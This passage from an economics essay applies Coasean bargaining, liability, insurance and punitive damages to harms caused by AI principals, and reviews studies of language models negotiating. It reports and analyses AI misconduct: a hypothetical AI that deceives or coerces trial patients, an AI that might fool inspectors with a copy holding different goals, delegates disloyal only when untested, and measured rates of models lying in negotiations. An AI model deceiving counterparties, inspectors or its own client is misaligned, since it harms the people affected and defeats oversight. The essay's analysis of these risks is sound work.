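If the two sides can still negotiate, they can correct the court's mistake. When the court sees 40% of the harm, moving from level 2 to level 1 costs the AI 6 (68 − 62) and improves the town's position by 36, from −48 to −12. Any payment from the town between 6 and 36 would therefore bring the discharge down to level 1. But the town would be paying to avoid a harm that it supposedly has a right to be free of.

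If the town compensates the AI instead, the court has to estimate the AI's loss, which may be harder still. A court that gave no weight to an AI's losses would let the town stop the plant without paying. The town would then choose level 0, and the total would fall from 50 to 0.

### When the injurer cannot pay

Damages can fail even when a court measures the harm perfectly, because the owner may be unable to pay them, as with the plant's owner who had left only 10 in the company. Suppose an activity is worth 40 to its owner and carries a 1% chance of a harm of 10,000. The expected harm is 100, so the activity should not go ahead. But if the owner has only 1,000, a court can take no more than that, and the owner expects to pay only 10. The owner therefore expects to gain 30 by going ahead, even though the expected result for everyone combined is a loss of 60.

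Lawyers call such an owner judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that people with limited assets both engage in too many dangerous activities and take too little care when they do.

The second effect depends on the liability rule. Suppose the owner can halve the risk by spending 8 on safety. This is worth doing because it reduces the expected harm by 50. Under strict liability, however, it reduces the owner's expected payment only from 10 to 5, so the owner won't spend the 8. Under a negligence rule, an owner who took proper care owes nothing, so spending 8 saves the whole 10. The owner then takes care but still goes ahead with the activity, even though its expected harm of 50 is more than the 40 it is worth.

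The same limit applies to the largest companies if the harm is large enough. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, and beyond that point the company has no financial reason to care whether the harm gets worse.

An AI principal with 1% of the world's resources would be in this position with respect to the other 99%. Suppose it could increase its holdings by 1% through an action that might ruin everyone else. If the most it expects to lose is everything it owns, the risk looks worth taking whenever the chance of ruin is below 1%.

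### Insurance and bonds

One remedy is to require the owner to insure against the full harm. The premium for a 1% chance of losing 10,000 is at least 100, so an activity worth 40 is no longer profitable. Owners will rarely buy this much cover by choice, because part of the premium goes towards losses they could never have paid themselves. In Shavell's example, an injurer with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends 70% of the premium on such losses.

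Insurance improves safety only if the insurer can see how careful its customers are. An insurer can check whether a nuclear plant has installed a safety device and reduce the premium if it has, but it will find it harder to check how well the plant trains its operators. If the insurer cannot see any of the owner's precautions and the law requires full cover, the owner has no financial reason to take care, because the premium stays the same and the insurer pays for every accident. With AI systems, an insurer could probably confirm that a company had run a particular test, but not predict how the system would behave in situations nobody had tested.

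A second remedy is to require a minimum level of assets, as Delaware's draft would for AI-run companies. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares the two remedies. In the example above, an owner with 4,000 in assets and a 1% chance of losing them all has an expected loss of 40, which cancels the gain. The required assets can therefore be much smaller than the harm of 10,000.

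But a requirement of 4,000 also shuts out people who ought to go ahead. An owner with 1,000 who valued the activity at 150 should do it, since the expected harm is only 100. Compulsory insurance would let this owner take part for a premium of 100. The advantage of the asset requirement is that owners keep their own money at stake. Shavell finds that either policy may be better when insurers can't observe care.

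A bond is an asset requirement in which the owner deposits the money with someone else, so that the owner can't move it out of reach before a trial. If an activity is worth g to the owner and the chance of harm is p, the bond has to be at least g/p to deter an owner with nothing else to lose. Bonds therefore work worst for rare disasters, because the required bond grows as the chance of harm falls. For a gain of 40, it is 4,000 if the chance is 1% and 40 million if the chance is one in a million.

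Insurance has trouble with those too. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses that hit many customers at once. The backstop would be modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on paying for nuclear accidents. It could encourage risk-taking, as in a similar arrangement Shavell mentions in banking, where government deposit insurance at a price that doesn't reflect risk gives banks a reason to make riskier loans. CSIS also proposes that governments license independent organisations to verify AI systems, which might let insurers and the government set prices according to risk.

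Insurance also depends on liability, because a company that owes nothing for a harm has little to insure against. Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, object to the idea that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the costs they create.

However, making the companies strictly liable might not help the victims. Geistfeld (2026) writes in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that many scholars favour strict liability because AI decisions are so opaque that victims could rarely prove negligence. Geistfeld replies that strict liability could greatly increase what potential victims pay to insure against injury, and would leave them worse off if this added cost exceeded the gain in safety.

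### Charging for the disaster that didn't happen

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed a way to charge AI companies for harms too large for anyone to pay for. Courts would award punitive damages in smaller cases that could have been warnings of a catastrophe. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces patients, and some of them fall ill and sue. The company presumably thought the system was safe to deploy, and the same mistake about a different system might have killed far more people than the trial harmed.

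The punitive award to one plaintiff is

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A).

- N is the expected harm that no court could make the company pay for, such as a small chance of human extinction multiplied by its cost.
- C_P is the plaintiff's own loss, and C_T is the total expected loss of everyone whom the company could compensate.
- E_P measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is connected to the catastrophe. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, it is 1, and if they reduce that risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.
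- E_A is the average of this measure over all the injuries that can be compensated.

Suppose N is 1,000, C_T is 50 and the plaintiff has lost 5. If the injury has an average connection to the catastrophe, the punitive award is 1,000 × 5/50 = 100. If the connection is a tenth of the average, as it might be for a billing error, the award is 10. Companies would then pay most for the kinds of failure that could have caused a catastrophe.

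N is hard to estimate. Weil suggests that researchers test whether a system is capable of each kind of catastrophe, then estimate how likely a capable system would be to cause it. The sum of these risks would be a minimum, because nobody will have thought of every way for things to go wrong. The estimate also has to reflect what a reasonable person would have believed when the company acted, so the jury must not raise it just because an accident later happened.

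The award may be more than the company can pay. Suppose a system had a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction, and a court counted only the roughly 8 billion people now alive, at $10 million each. Punitive damages would total $80 billion, which a few companies could pay. If the chance were one in 10,000, the total would be $8 trillion, and the company would be judgment-proof again. According to a notice for a talk at Harvard College (2026), Weil's wider framework combines punitive damages with insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. The insurance would help with an $80 billion award but probably not with an $8 trillion one.

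A company might also prevent the small injuries that warn of a catastrophe without making the catastrophe less likely. Weil concedes this in a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and answers that courts should give a lot of weight to how closely each injury is connected to the catastrophe. That works as long as there are some injuries. But the formula multiplies everything by the plaintiff's loss, so if the company prevents every small injury, nobody can sue and it pays nothing for the risk that remains.

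In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability has trouble with dangers that might never produce a small accident. He adds that liability also can't address the way one laboratory's progress pushes its rivals to move faster and take less care, because holding the first laboratory responsible for what the others do would be neither appropriate nor feasible.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung conclude that tort law (the law of compensation for wrongs) should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* because he thinks liability directly addresses the core problem. His proposal is most convincing for companies that expect some accidents and can pay for them. It is much less effective against an AI principal that behaves perfectly until it does something catastrophic.

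### Which harms a price can settle

| Harm | Example | Can a price settle it? | Suitable protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reversible and local | The plant's discharge into the river | Yes | Consent if the parties are few, damages if they are many |
| Large but insurable | A tank at the plant bursts and floods the town | Yes, if someone able to pay stands behind the owner | Damages, with compulsory insurance or a bond |
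| Irreversible or extinction-level | An engineered pathogen | No, because damages would come too late | A ban, or a strict limit on the total risk |
| To people or values with no one at the table | Poisoned groundwater that people will drink in 200 years | Not between the AI and the town | Limits that the two of them can't bargain away |

Some cases fall under more than one heading. Extinction, for example, would also harm everyone who might have lived later, and none of those people can ask for a price.

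Krier accepts that bargaining has a limit of this kind. He says that a "recipe for ruin", such as an easy way to build nuclear weapons or a simple method for making a devastating pathogen, "is not an externality to be bargained over". A person who intends to release a pathogen isn't looking for a deal. Krier leaves such cases to the state, which would set absolute limits on AI agents' actions before any bargaining starts.

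That covers anyone who sets out to cause a catastrophe. It is less clear what to do about useful activities with a very small chance of causing one by accident. Banning every activity with any chance of catastrophe would rule out a great deal of biology and AI research, and probably much else.

It might seem that no price can apply here because nobody would be left to receive it. But this is only true of damages, which come after the harm. People accept small risks of death for money all the time, for example by taking dangerous jobs, and they can spend the money if they survive. If each of 8 billion people would accept a one-in-a-million chance of extinction for $10, an AI could in principle buy everyone's permission for $80 billion. (This equals Weil's total because a life is again worth $10 million.)

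In practice, an AI could not buy consent from 8 billion people, and future people could not consent at all. A government might accept payment on its citizens' behalf, but it would then be setting the price, so citizens would have a liability rule when they thought they had a property rule. An AI that has paid a fixed sum also has no further reason to be careful.

A bigger problem is that small risks add up. If AI principals carried out 100,000 such activities a year, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of ending humanity, the chance of extinction would be almost 10% a year and about 63% over ten years. Extinction within a century would be almost certain, even though each activity might look like a good bargain on its own.

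The limit therefore has to apply to the total. Governments could cap the combined chance of ruin from all such activities at one in 10,000 a year, and issue 100 permits that each allow a one-in-a-million chance. AI principals could trade the permits, so they would go to whoever could make the most use of them, but nobody could pay to increase the number of permits. The same kind of cap would stop plants from multiplying along the river.

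The comparison fails because a laboratory can sample a river every hour, but nobody can test whether the chance of a disaster is one in a million or one in 10,000. If the estimates were a hundred times too low, the 100 permits would together allow about a 1% chance of disaster each year. Permits make sense only where experience or well-understood physics supports the estimate. For a new kind of AI system or pathogen, where experts might disagree by a factor of a thousand, a ban is safer until they know more.

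A ban also requires somebody strong enough to enforce it. Krier can assume a state with authority over both sides because his AI agents work for its citizens. Humans and AI principals who each control their own resources would first have to set up an authority that both obeyed.

### What each remedy requires people to know

A Pigouvian tax on the river has the same weakness as damages. If the tax authority saw only 40% of the harm, the AI would choose level 2, as it did after the court's mistake. The authority's task is also slightly harder, because it has to estimate the harm at every level in advance, whereas a court can measure the harm that actually occurred.

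When the danger is a rare accident, the tax has a large advantage. The owner with 1,000 could not pay for a harm of 10,000, but could pay a tax of 100 before starting, and would give up the activity if it were worth only 40. The tax is compulsory insurance with the premium going to the state. Like an insurer, the state has to know the probability of an accident, but an insurer has a stronger reason to investigate because it loses its own money if it guesses too low.

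| Remedy | Who needs the information | What they need to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consent | The AI and the town | What each level of discharge is worth to them |
| Damages | A court | The harm that occurred |
| Tax on discharge | A tax authority | The harm at each level, in advance |
| Compulsory insurance | An insurer | The chance and size of the harm, and how careful the owner is |
| Bond | A regulator | The owner's gain and the chance of the harm |
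| Weil's punitive damages | A jury | The chance and cost of a catastrophe, and its connection to each injury |
| Ban | A legislature | Whether the activity is too dangerous at any price |

Weil's proposal needs the most information. If experts can estimate N well enough to persuade a jury, a regulator could ask the same experts and charge the company N before it deploys the system. The charge would then also cover dangers that give no warning. The main argument for leaving the estimate to juries is that they need one only when something has gone wrong, while a regulator would need one for every system.

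Consent requires the least of the state, but the two sides may hide what they know from each other. They also still need the state to decide who holds the right in dispute, because until then neither side knows what it can sell. Deryugina, Moore and Tol (2021), in *Environmental Applications of the Coase Theorem*, reviewed prominent court cases and found that one major reason people end up in court instead of bargaining is that they disagree about whether the polluter had the right to pollute.

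Andrei and Garlappi (2025), in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, propose a charge that needs less information than a tax. The charge is the gap between a firm's activity and the average, multiplied by a price that depends on a result everyone can observe. If the activity is harmful, firms above the average pay and firms below it receive money. Suppose there were many plants on the river, the average discharge was level 1, and the water tests led to a price of 30. A plant at level 2 would pay 30 and a plant at level 0 would receive 30. The payments balance, and the regulator doesn't have to learn any plant's private information, but it still has to decide how much cleaner water is worth.

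One proposed application of the scheme is to an AI arms race, where firms that invested more than the average would pay those that invested less. The scheme can't help a town with only one AI-run plant upstream, because that plant's investment would always equal the average and it would never pay anything. It also sets the price after the outcome is known, which is too late if the outcome is extinction.

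## Finding a price when each side hides what the deal is worth

A property rule requires little of the state, but the AI and the town must find a price on their own. In the river example this was easy because both sides could see the same table of gains and losses. In practice, each side would know only its own numbers and would have to guess the other's.

### What cheap negotiation can do

Krier's main claim is that personal AI agents could remove most of the cost of making a deal. He expects them to handle the search, negotiation and checking almost instantly. On the street where a family charges diesel trucks to enter, each truck's agent would work out at once whether to pay or take another route. If a neighbour in labour needed the quickest way to hospital, the other residents' agents would drop their prices to clear the road. Automated escrow, in which a third party holds the money until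 both sides have done their part, could replace many lawsuits. Krier thinks work that costs $10,000 in legal fees today might one day cost pennies.

In the river case, bargaining costs of 40 ruled out a deal if the AI held the right to discharge. If delegates did the bargaining at a cost of 1, the deal would go ahead and the total would rise from 20 to 49.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, also expect AI agents to lower the costs of searching, communicating and contracting. They think some new kinds of market could become practical because agents would make it easier to find out what people want and verify who they are. But they warn that agents may also cause congestion and make prices harder to compare, and they leave the net effect on welfare as an empirical question. A commenter on Krier's essay gave job applications as an example of congestion. AI makes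 tailored applications trivial to send, so employers get more of them and find it harder to pick the right person, partly because the effort of applying no longer shows that an applicant is serious.

Low-cost communication also doesn't make people honest. Suppose that using the street saves a truck 6 and the family would accept 4 to let it through. Any fee between 4 and 6 would suit both. But the family's agent doesn't know how much the truck would save, so it may ask for 7 to try to earn more. The truck then takes the other route, and the two sides lose a deal worth 2 even though their agents can exchange messages for free.

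### Why some good deals have to fail

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this problem has no general solution. Their theorem applies under the following conditions:

- One buyer and one seller bargain over one indivisible thing, such as permission to discharge at level 1.
- Each knows what the thing is worth to them, but knows only how likely the other side's possible values are. The two values are independent, so knowing one is no help in guessing the other.
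- The two ranges of possible values overlap, and every value within each range is possible.
- Both sides are risk-neutral, which means that they care about their average gain and not about how much it varies.
- Either side can refuse to take part if it expects to lose.
- Nobody outside the deal adds money to it.

Under these conditions, no method of bargaining, whether haggling, sealed offers or arbitration, guarantees a deal whenever the buyer values the thing more than the seller does. The proof covers every method at once by using an imaginary mediator, who asks each side for its value and then bargains on that side's behalf exactly as that side would have. Neither side has a reason to lie to this mediator. If any method were fully efficient, a mediator of this kind could match it, so proving that no such mediator can be fully efficient rules out every method.

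Getting both sides to reveal their true values is expensive. Suppose the town holds the right to clean water and must decide only whether to allow level 1. The town thinks level 1 is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 100 to the AI, and the AI thinks the same about the town's loss. If the mediator approves every deal in which the AI gains more than the town loses, an AI with a gain of 70 gets permission 70% of the time.

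That AI could instead claim a gain of 69. It would get permission 69% of the time, on the same terms as an AI whose gain really was 69, but each permission would be worth 1 more to it. It will therefore lie unless it gets at least 0.69 more by telling the truth than the other AI gets. An AI with a gain of 69 must get at least 0.68 more than one with a gain of 68, and so on down to 0. These steps add up to about 24 for an AI with a gain of 70, and the average over all possible gains is 16.7.

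The town is tempted to exaggerate its loss, so the mediator also has to leave it 16.7 on average. But the deals create an average gain of only 16.7, so the mediator would need twice the money available. The textbook chapter *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* explains that, in general, the mediator has to offer a party the entire gain from the deal to get it to tell the truth, and can't do this for both parties.

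Economists usually give this example on a scale from 0 to 1. Efficient trade would then yield an average gain of 1/6, but an outsider would have to add a subsidy of 1/6 to make it possible. Without a subsidy, the best the two sides can do is trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. This yields an average gain of 9/64, or about 84% of the full gain. The worthwhile deals that fail, about 44% of them, are those with the least to gain.

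In a simple game that achieves this, both sides name a price at the same time, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. On the river's scale, the AI does best by offering two thirds of its gain plus 8.3, and the town does best by asking for two thirds of its loss plus 25.

| AI's gain | Town's loss | AI offers | Town asks | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
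| 70 | 20 | 55 | 38.3 | Deal at 46.7 |
| 60 | 35 | 48.3 | 48.3 | Deal at 48.3, but only just |
| 40 | 20 | 35 | 38.3 | No deal, and a gain of 20 is lost |

With the original numbers, the deal goes through at a price close to the even split of 45. The gap of 30 between what a cut to level 1 is worth to the town and what it costs the AI is just enough. If the cut had cost the AI 40, the deal would have failed and the river would have stayed at level 2, its dirtiest. When a deal fails, the discharge stays at level 2 if the AI holds the right and at level 0 if the town does.

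### Ways round the theorem

Two sides don't need to know each other's exact values if they can tell in advance that a deal is worthwhile. If everyone knew that level 1 was worth at least 50 to the AI and cost the town at most 40, they could set a price of 45 and both would accept it. Myerson and Satterthwaite give another exception, where the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. The only worthwhile deal is between a seller at 1 and a buyer at 3, and a fixed price of 2 always produces it. But the fixed price no longer produces every worthwhile deal once there is even a small chance of every value in between.

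The two sides could also agree on the rules before they know their own values. Earlier work by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet showed that fully efficient bargaining needs no subsidy if people can't drop out once they know what the deal is worth to them. In the river example, each side would gain 8.3 on average if they shared the benefit equally, so both would have a reason to sign. But an AI whose gain turned out to be less than about 41 would expect to lose by taking part, as would a town whose loss turned out to be more than about 59, so the agreement would have to be binding.

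Shared ownership can also help. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer showed in 1987 that partners who each own part of an asset can often arrange for whoever values it most to end up with all of it. Suppose the plant may discharge at level 1 every other day, so the AI and the town each own half of the right. If the AI exaggerates what the right is worth to it, it may have to buy the town's half at a high price, and if it understates the value, it may have to sell its own half cheaply. It has less to gain from lying because it doesn't know whether it will be the buyer or the seller.

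If half the days bring half the gain and half the harm, full efficiency is possible without a subsidy whenever the plant starts with about 21% to 79% of the days. Giving the whole right to one side, as in the river example so far, is the worst case.

Sometimes nobody needs to report a value, because a payment can depend on something everybody sees, as in Andrei and Garlappi's scheme for large groups of firms. They prove that the price in their scheme matches the one a competitive market in the externality would produce. The plant and the town could likewise agree that the AI will pay for whatever loss the water tests reveal, and the AI would then choose level 1, as it did under accurate damages. The town would still not be compensated for any loss the tests can't measure, such as the lost pleasure of a clean river.

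### If an AI could prove what it wants

Unlike a person, an AI may eventually be able to prove what the discharge is worth to it. It could do so if researchers were able to inspect it and reliably work out its goals, but nobody can yet do this for a large AI system.

Only the town would then have a secret, which makes full efficiency possible. For example, the AI could offer its whole gain of 70, and the town would accept whenever its loss was smaller. But the AI would gain nothing from this deal, so an AI with a large gain would have a reason to refuse inspection.

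Refusing would also reveal something about the AI's gain, though. An AI with a gain of only 30 would gladly prove it, because that would lower the price, so the town would assume that any AI that refused had a larger gain. An AI with a gain of 40 would then want to prove that its gain was no higher, and so on, until only the AIs with the largest gains still refused.

Krier suggests protecting people's privacy with zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. An AI could in principle use one to prove that its gain was at least 50 without giving the exact number. That is all the town needs to know before accepting a fixed price of 45 from an AI that can afford it. But someone trustworthy would first have to measure the gain, because the proof can't show that the number it is based on is correct. The AI might also mislead that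 person by having them inspect a copy of itself that has different goals.

Some of the theorem's other conditions may not hold on a river. The textbook chapter mentions a 1991 result by Preston McAfee that efficient trade can be possible when the quantity can vary continuously, as a discharge can. Garratt and Pycia (2014) find in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that, for goods people want more of as they get richer, efficient trade is possible if people's utility doesn't depend too strongly on their private information. So wealth effects may sometimes make bargaining more efficient, even though they undermine the Coase theorem's invariance claim.

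Having many buyers and sellers also helps. A later version of *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites many papers showing that trade approaches full efficiency as their numbers grow. A hundred plants trading discharge permits with each other would lose very little to bluffing, but a town bargaining with a single upstream plant would not get this benefit.

### How well language models bargain

The theorem also assumes that both sides play equilibrium strategies, where each does the best it can given what the other is doing. Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, replaced this assumption with a model in which traders think only a limited number of steps ahead. If nobody can tell how many steps a trader thinks, the only rules that keep traders honest pick a price at random and let each side accept or refuse it. Language models might not play equilibrium strategies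 either, which is a reason to look at how they actually bargain.

Language models from 2024 bargained about as well as people when players had private values. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player had private values for most of the colours. They then had groups of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro agents play from the same starting positions. In games with three colours, people achieved 59% of the largest possible gain and GPT-4o achieved 62%. People proposed trades that looked fair but that others often rejected, while GPT-4o made more generous offers that its copies usually accepted. A program written specially for the game did better than both, achieving up to 80% by making greedy offers, even though many were refused.

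Newer models reach a deal almost every time. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew the demand for a product bargained over quantity and payment with a seller who didn't. The prompts explained the payoffs and probabilities but gave no advice on strategy. The models agreed in 98.9% of the negotiations and captured 95.4% of the possible gain. That share is higher than the 84% in Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, but their theorem doesn't apply here because only the buyer had private information.

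The models were slow, however. Liang and Xu found that they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which both sides play their best strategies and draw the correct conclusions from each other's offers. If the gain shrinks with every round, the delay destroys between 21% and 34% of it. Liang and Xu treat this shrinkage as a stress test, and it may not matter much when two programs can exchange offers in seconds. It would matter on the river if each round meant another month of discharge at level 2.

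In 19.2% of the weakest models' negotiations, one party accepted a contract that lost it money. This fell to 0.6% for mid-tier models and zero for the strongest. An automatic check that blocks any loss-making deal would prevent most of the damage if the client knows what the deal is worth.

The river is more like the setting in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), where both sides had a secret limit and sometimes no worthwhile deal existed. Five frontier models played 15,000 negotiations, each as both buyer and seller against every model. The most successful one opened with an extreme offer and then made measured concessions. It got the largest share of the gain and the most deals, although one might expect tough bargaining to lose some deals. A model that conceded quickly got the smallest share and the fewest deals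 when it was the buyer.

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small Qwen3 models to bargain. They first had the models imitate example negotiations, which roughly doubled the models' share of the gain but led to fewer deals. Then they used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, against a fixed frontier opponent. The models made more deals but lost some of the extra share. The researchers blame the reward, which did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal. The developer's choice of reward therefore affects whether a delegate tries to get good terms or just to close the deal, and the client might never find out which.

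### When one side negotiates much better

AI negotiators can already beat trained people at haggling over a price. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had business-school students sell a property to GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course. GPT-5 took 60.3% of the gain in a balanced sample of 68 successful negotiations. The students had received extra coaching for a second exercise, a job negotiation with seven issues. They took 53.8% of the gain in 40 of these negotiations, but the difference from an even split could easily have been chance. GPT-5 is no longer a frontier model, so the gap in haggling may be larger now.

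In the river example, an AI that took 60.3% of the gain would pay the town about 40 instead of 45. An AI that was far better at negotiating might pay only 21. If the AI held the right instead, it could charge the town almost 60 to cut back to level 1, leaving the town barely better off than with no deal.

The right to refuse protects the town only if it knows what the deal will cost it. If the AI persuaded the town that level 1 would cost it only 10 when the true cost was 20, the town might accept 15 and end up 5 worse off than if it had refused.

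The town could protect itself by naming a price and refusing to haggle. If the town's loss is 20 and it has no idea where the AI's gain lies between 0 and 100, its expected profit from naming a price p is (p − 20) × (100 − p)/100, which is largest when p is 60. An AI with a gain of 70 would accept, and the town would keep 40 of the 50 the deal creates. But the two would miss every deal in which the AI's gain was between 20 and 60, so this method achieves only 75% of the possible joint gain on average. The town must also be able to stick to its price if the AI turns down 60 and offers 30 instead.

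A better option might be to hire an agent as good as the other side's. Krier suggests that governments or charities could pay for basic agents for people who can't afford one, much as governments pay for public defenders. He expects agents to keep getting cheaper, and points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's.

The evidence on whether a basic agent would be good enough is mixed. Liang and Xu describe Project Deal, in which Anthropic's employees had Claude agents trade their personal belongings. The more capable agents sold for more and bought for less. In Liang and Xu's own experiments, replacing a GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini reduced the buyer's share of the gain only from 37.9% to 35.2%. When models from different companies traded, the more capable one did not always do better. Alibaba's most capable Qwen model kept just 27% of the gain when selling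 to other companies' best models.

The level of patience set in the agents' prompts mattered more than any of this, explaining 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment was designed to produce. A town with a basic agent could therefore do quite well if someone set the agent up properly.

But all of these models are close enough in ability to compare meaningfully. An AI principal might be far more capable than any delegate the town could trust. Christiano's strategy-stealing argument has the same weakness. If the town has no delegate that can match the AI, a posted price is safer than sending a weak delegate to haggle.

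### Whether a client can tell that its delegate is loyal

Krier says "the hardest part" is designing an agent that is aligned with its user and providing evidence that it is. He relies mostly on competition to address this. If switching is easy, people will leave agents that serve them badly, so companies will have to make loyal ones to keep their customers.

This works only if people notice when a delegate serves them badly. A town that receives 40 for its permission can't see that the AI would have paid 60. If there is no deal, the town can't tell whether its delegate asked for too much or the AI's gain was too small. Even two perfect negotiators would miss 44% of the worthwhile deals in Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, so a failed negotiation is only weak evidence of a bad delegate.

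The town could learn more from practice negotiations in which a tester sets both sides' values, as the researchers did in their experiments. These would reveal an incompetent delegate, but might not reveal a disloyal one that could recognise a test or that was disloyal only when dealing with a particular AI.

Above all, the town needs to keep its own loss secret. If the AI learned that the loss was 20, it could offer 21 and refuse to go higher, saving 24 compared with an even split. To check for leaks, the town could occasionally give its delegate a false number. If it gave a loss of 35 and the AI suddenly refused to pay more than 36, the town would have reason to suspect a leak.

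The company that supplies the delegate may have its own interests. Shahidi and colleagues expect firms to make money from agents, and they think much depends on whether an agent works within one platform or across several. A delegate supplied by a platform that earns a fee on every sale might be too eager to close a deal. And if the AI upstream and the town's delegate were copies of the same model, they might share goals that the town doesn't have.

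A loyal delegate may also lie to everyone else. Zhu and colleagues measured how often models lied in negotiations, and the rates ranged from about 11% for Grok 4 to 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, with GPT-5.2 at 34%. Lying was often more common when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 23.3% in negotiations with several issues but 50.4% in those over price alone, probably because claims about costs and rival offers are hard to check. Models that lied more than their opponents took a slightly larger share of the gain.

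If clients pick delegates by results, they will therefore tend to pick ones that lie. This is bad for clients as a group, because nobody will believe a delegate even when it truthfully says that a price is too low. It should also worry each client, since a delegate that is good at deceiving the other side could probably deceive its own client.

### Learning the cost while bargaining

So far, each side has known what the deal is worth to itself. But before a plant starts discharging, a town may not know how much illness the discharge will cause or how much its people will mind the smell. In *Learning to Mitigate Externalities*, Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues (2024) asked whether the Coase theorem still holds when both parties have to learn their own payoffs by trial and error.

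In the model, an upstream player and a downstream player each choose an action in every round and then see their own results. The downstream player's result depends on both choices. If the two can't pay each other, the upstream player learns which action is best for itself, and the downstream player keeps suffering the harm. Total welfare then falls short of the best possible by about the same amount in every round.

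The downstream player solves this problem with payments. It first finds the smallest payment that will get the upstream player to take each action, by repeatedly halving the range of possible payments. Suppose the AI has the right to discharge and the town wants it to cut back to level 1. The town offers 50 and the AI cuts back. It then offers 25 and the AI doesn't. The AI accepts 37.5 and then 31.25 but refuses 28.1, and the town closes in on 30, the smallest payment the AI will accept.

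Once it knows the price of each level, the town tries them out and compares what it is left with.

| Discharge level | Payment the AI needs | Town's loss from the discharge | Town's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | −100 |
| 1 | 30 | 20 | −50 |
| 2 | 0 | 80 | −80 |

The town settles on level 1, the efficient level. Scheid and colleagues prove that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero with this method, and that it also works if the other side holds the right.

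But the method needs many rounds. The paper's bound on the total loss grows roughly as T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds, so halving the average loss can take 16 times as many. Its simulation, with ten possible actions, ran for 5 million rounds, which would take about 570 years at one round an hour. A choice among three levels would need far fewer. The method is also useless for harms that take decades to appear, and dangerous for harms that nobody can undo, because the town can learn how much harm an action does only by letting it happen.

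The proof also relies on the upstream player accepting almost every payment worth accepting. But the method leaves the AI with a total of 100, the same as it would have had with no deal, while the town keeps the entire gain. An AI that thought ahead would turn down the first offer of 50, even though cutting back costs it only 30. The town would conclude that 50 was too low and offer 75 next.

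## Bringing in everyone affected

So far the town has bargained as one party, but a deal needs either the money or the consent of its households. Suppose there are 60 households and they suffer equally. A cut from level 2 to level 1 then saves each household 1, and the harm that remains at level 1 costs each a third.

If the AI holds the right to discharge, the households have to raise at least 30 to bring the plant down to level 1. A household that pays nothing still gets the cleaner water if enough others pay, so each is tempted to let its neighbours pay, which economists call free-riding.

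If the households hold the right and each can refuse, the AI needs all 60 to agree. A household that delays or overstates its price to get a larger share is a holdout. If two households ask for 30 each and the other 58 ask only for what they lose, the total is 79, and an AI that would gain 70 will not make the deal.

### Who turns up to pay

Dixit and Olson (2000), in *Does voluntary participation undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that earlier work overlooked what "voluntary" means, which is that each person first decides alone whether to take part, and only those who do then bargain. In their simple model of a public good, which people enjoy whether or not they paid for it, the results range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient result.

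In the river example, suppose the AI asks for 30, its lowest price, and the households that come to a meeting split the bill. If 31 come, each pays about 0.97 and saves 1. None of them wants to stay at home, because the other 30 would then each have to pay 1 to save 1, and would drop the deal. So the cut happens, although 29 households pay nothing. Nobody coming is also a stable outcome, since one household can't pay 30 alone.

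Now suppose it costs a household 0.04 to attend. The 31 households would each gain only 0.03 from the deal, less than the cost of attending. If more than 31 came, any one of them could stay at home and still get the cleaner water without that cost. Staying at home is now best whatever the others do, so the plant stays at level 2, although the town as a whole could have gained 30.

AI delegates could promise that their households will pay only if all 60 do. Every household's payment would then be decisive, but the promise is hard to keep. If one household refused, the other 59 could still pay the 30 units and gain about half a unit each, so they would be tempted to go ahead without it.

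Dixit and Olson outline a form of coercion that would restore efficiency. Towns already have such a power because they can tax. A council could charge each household 0.75, pay the AI 45 and leave each household 0.25 better off. The river example assumes such a council. But the council can't tax a village further downstream, so the village can still benefit from what the town pays for without contributing.

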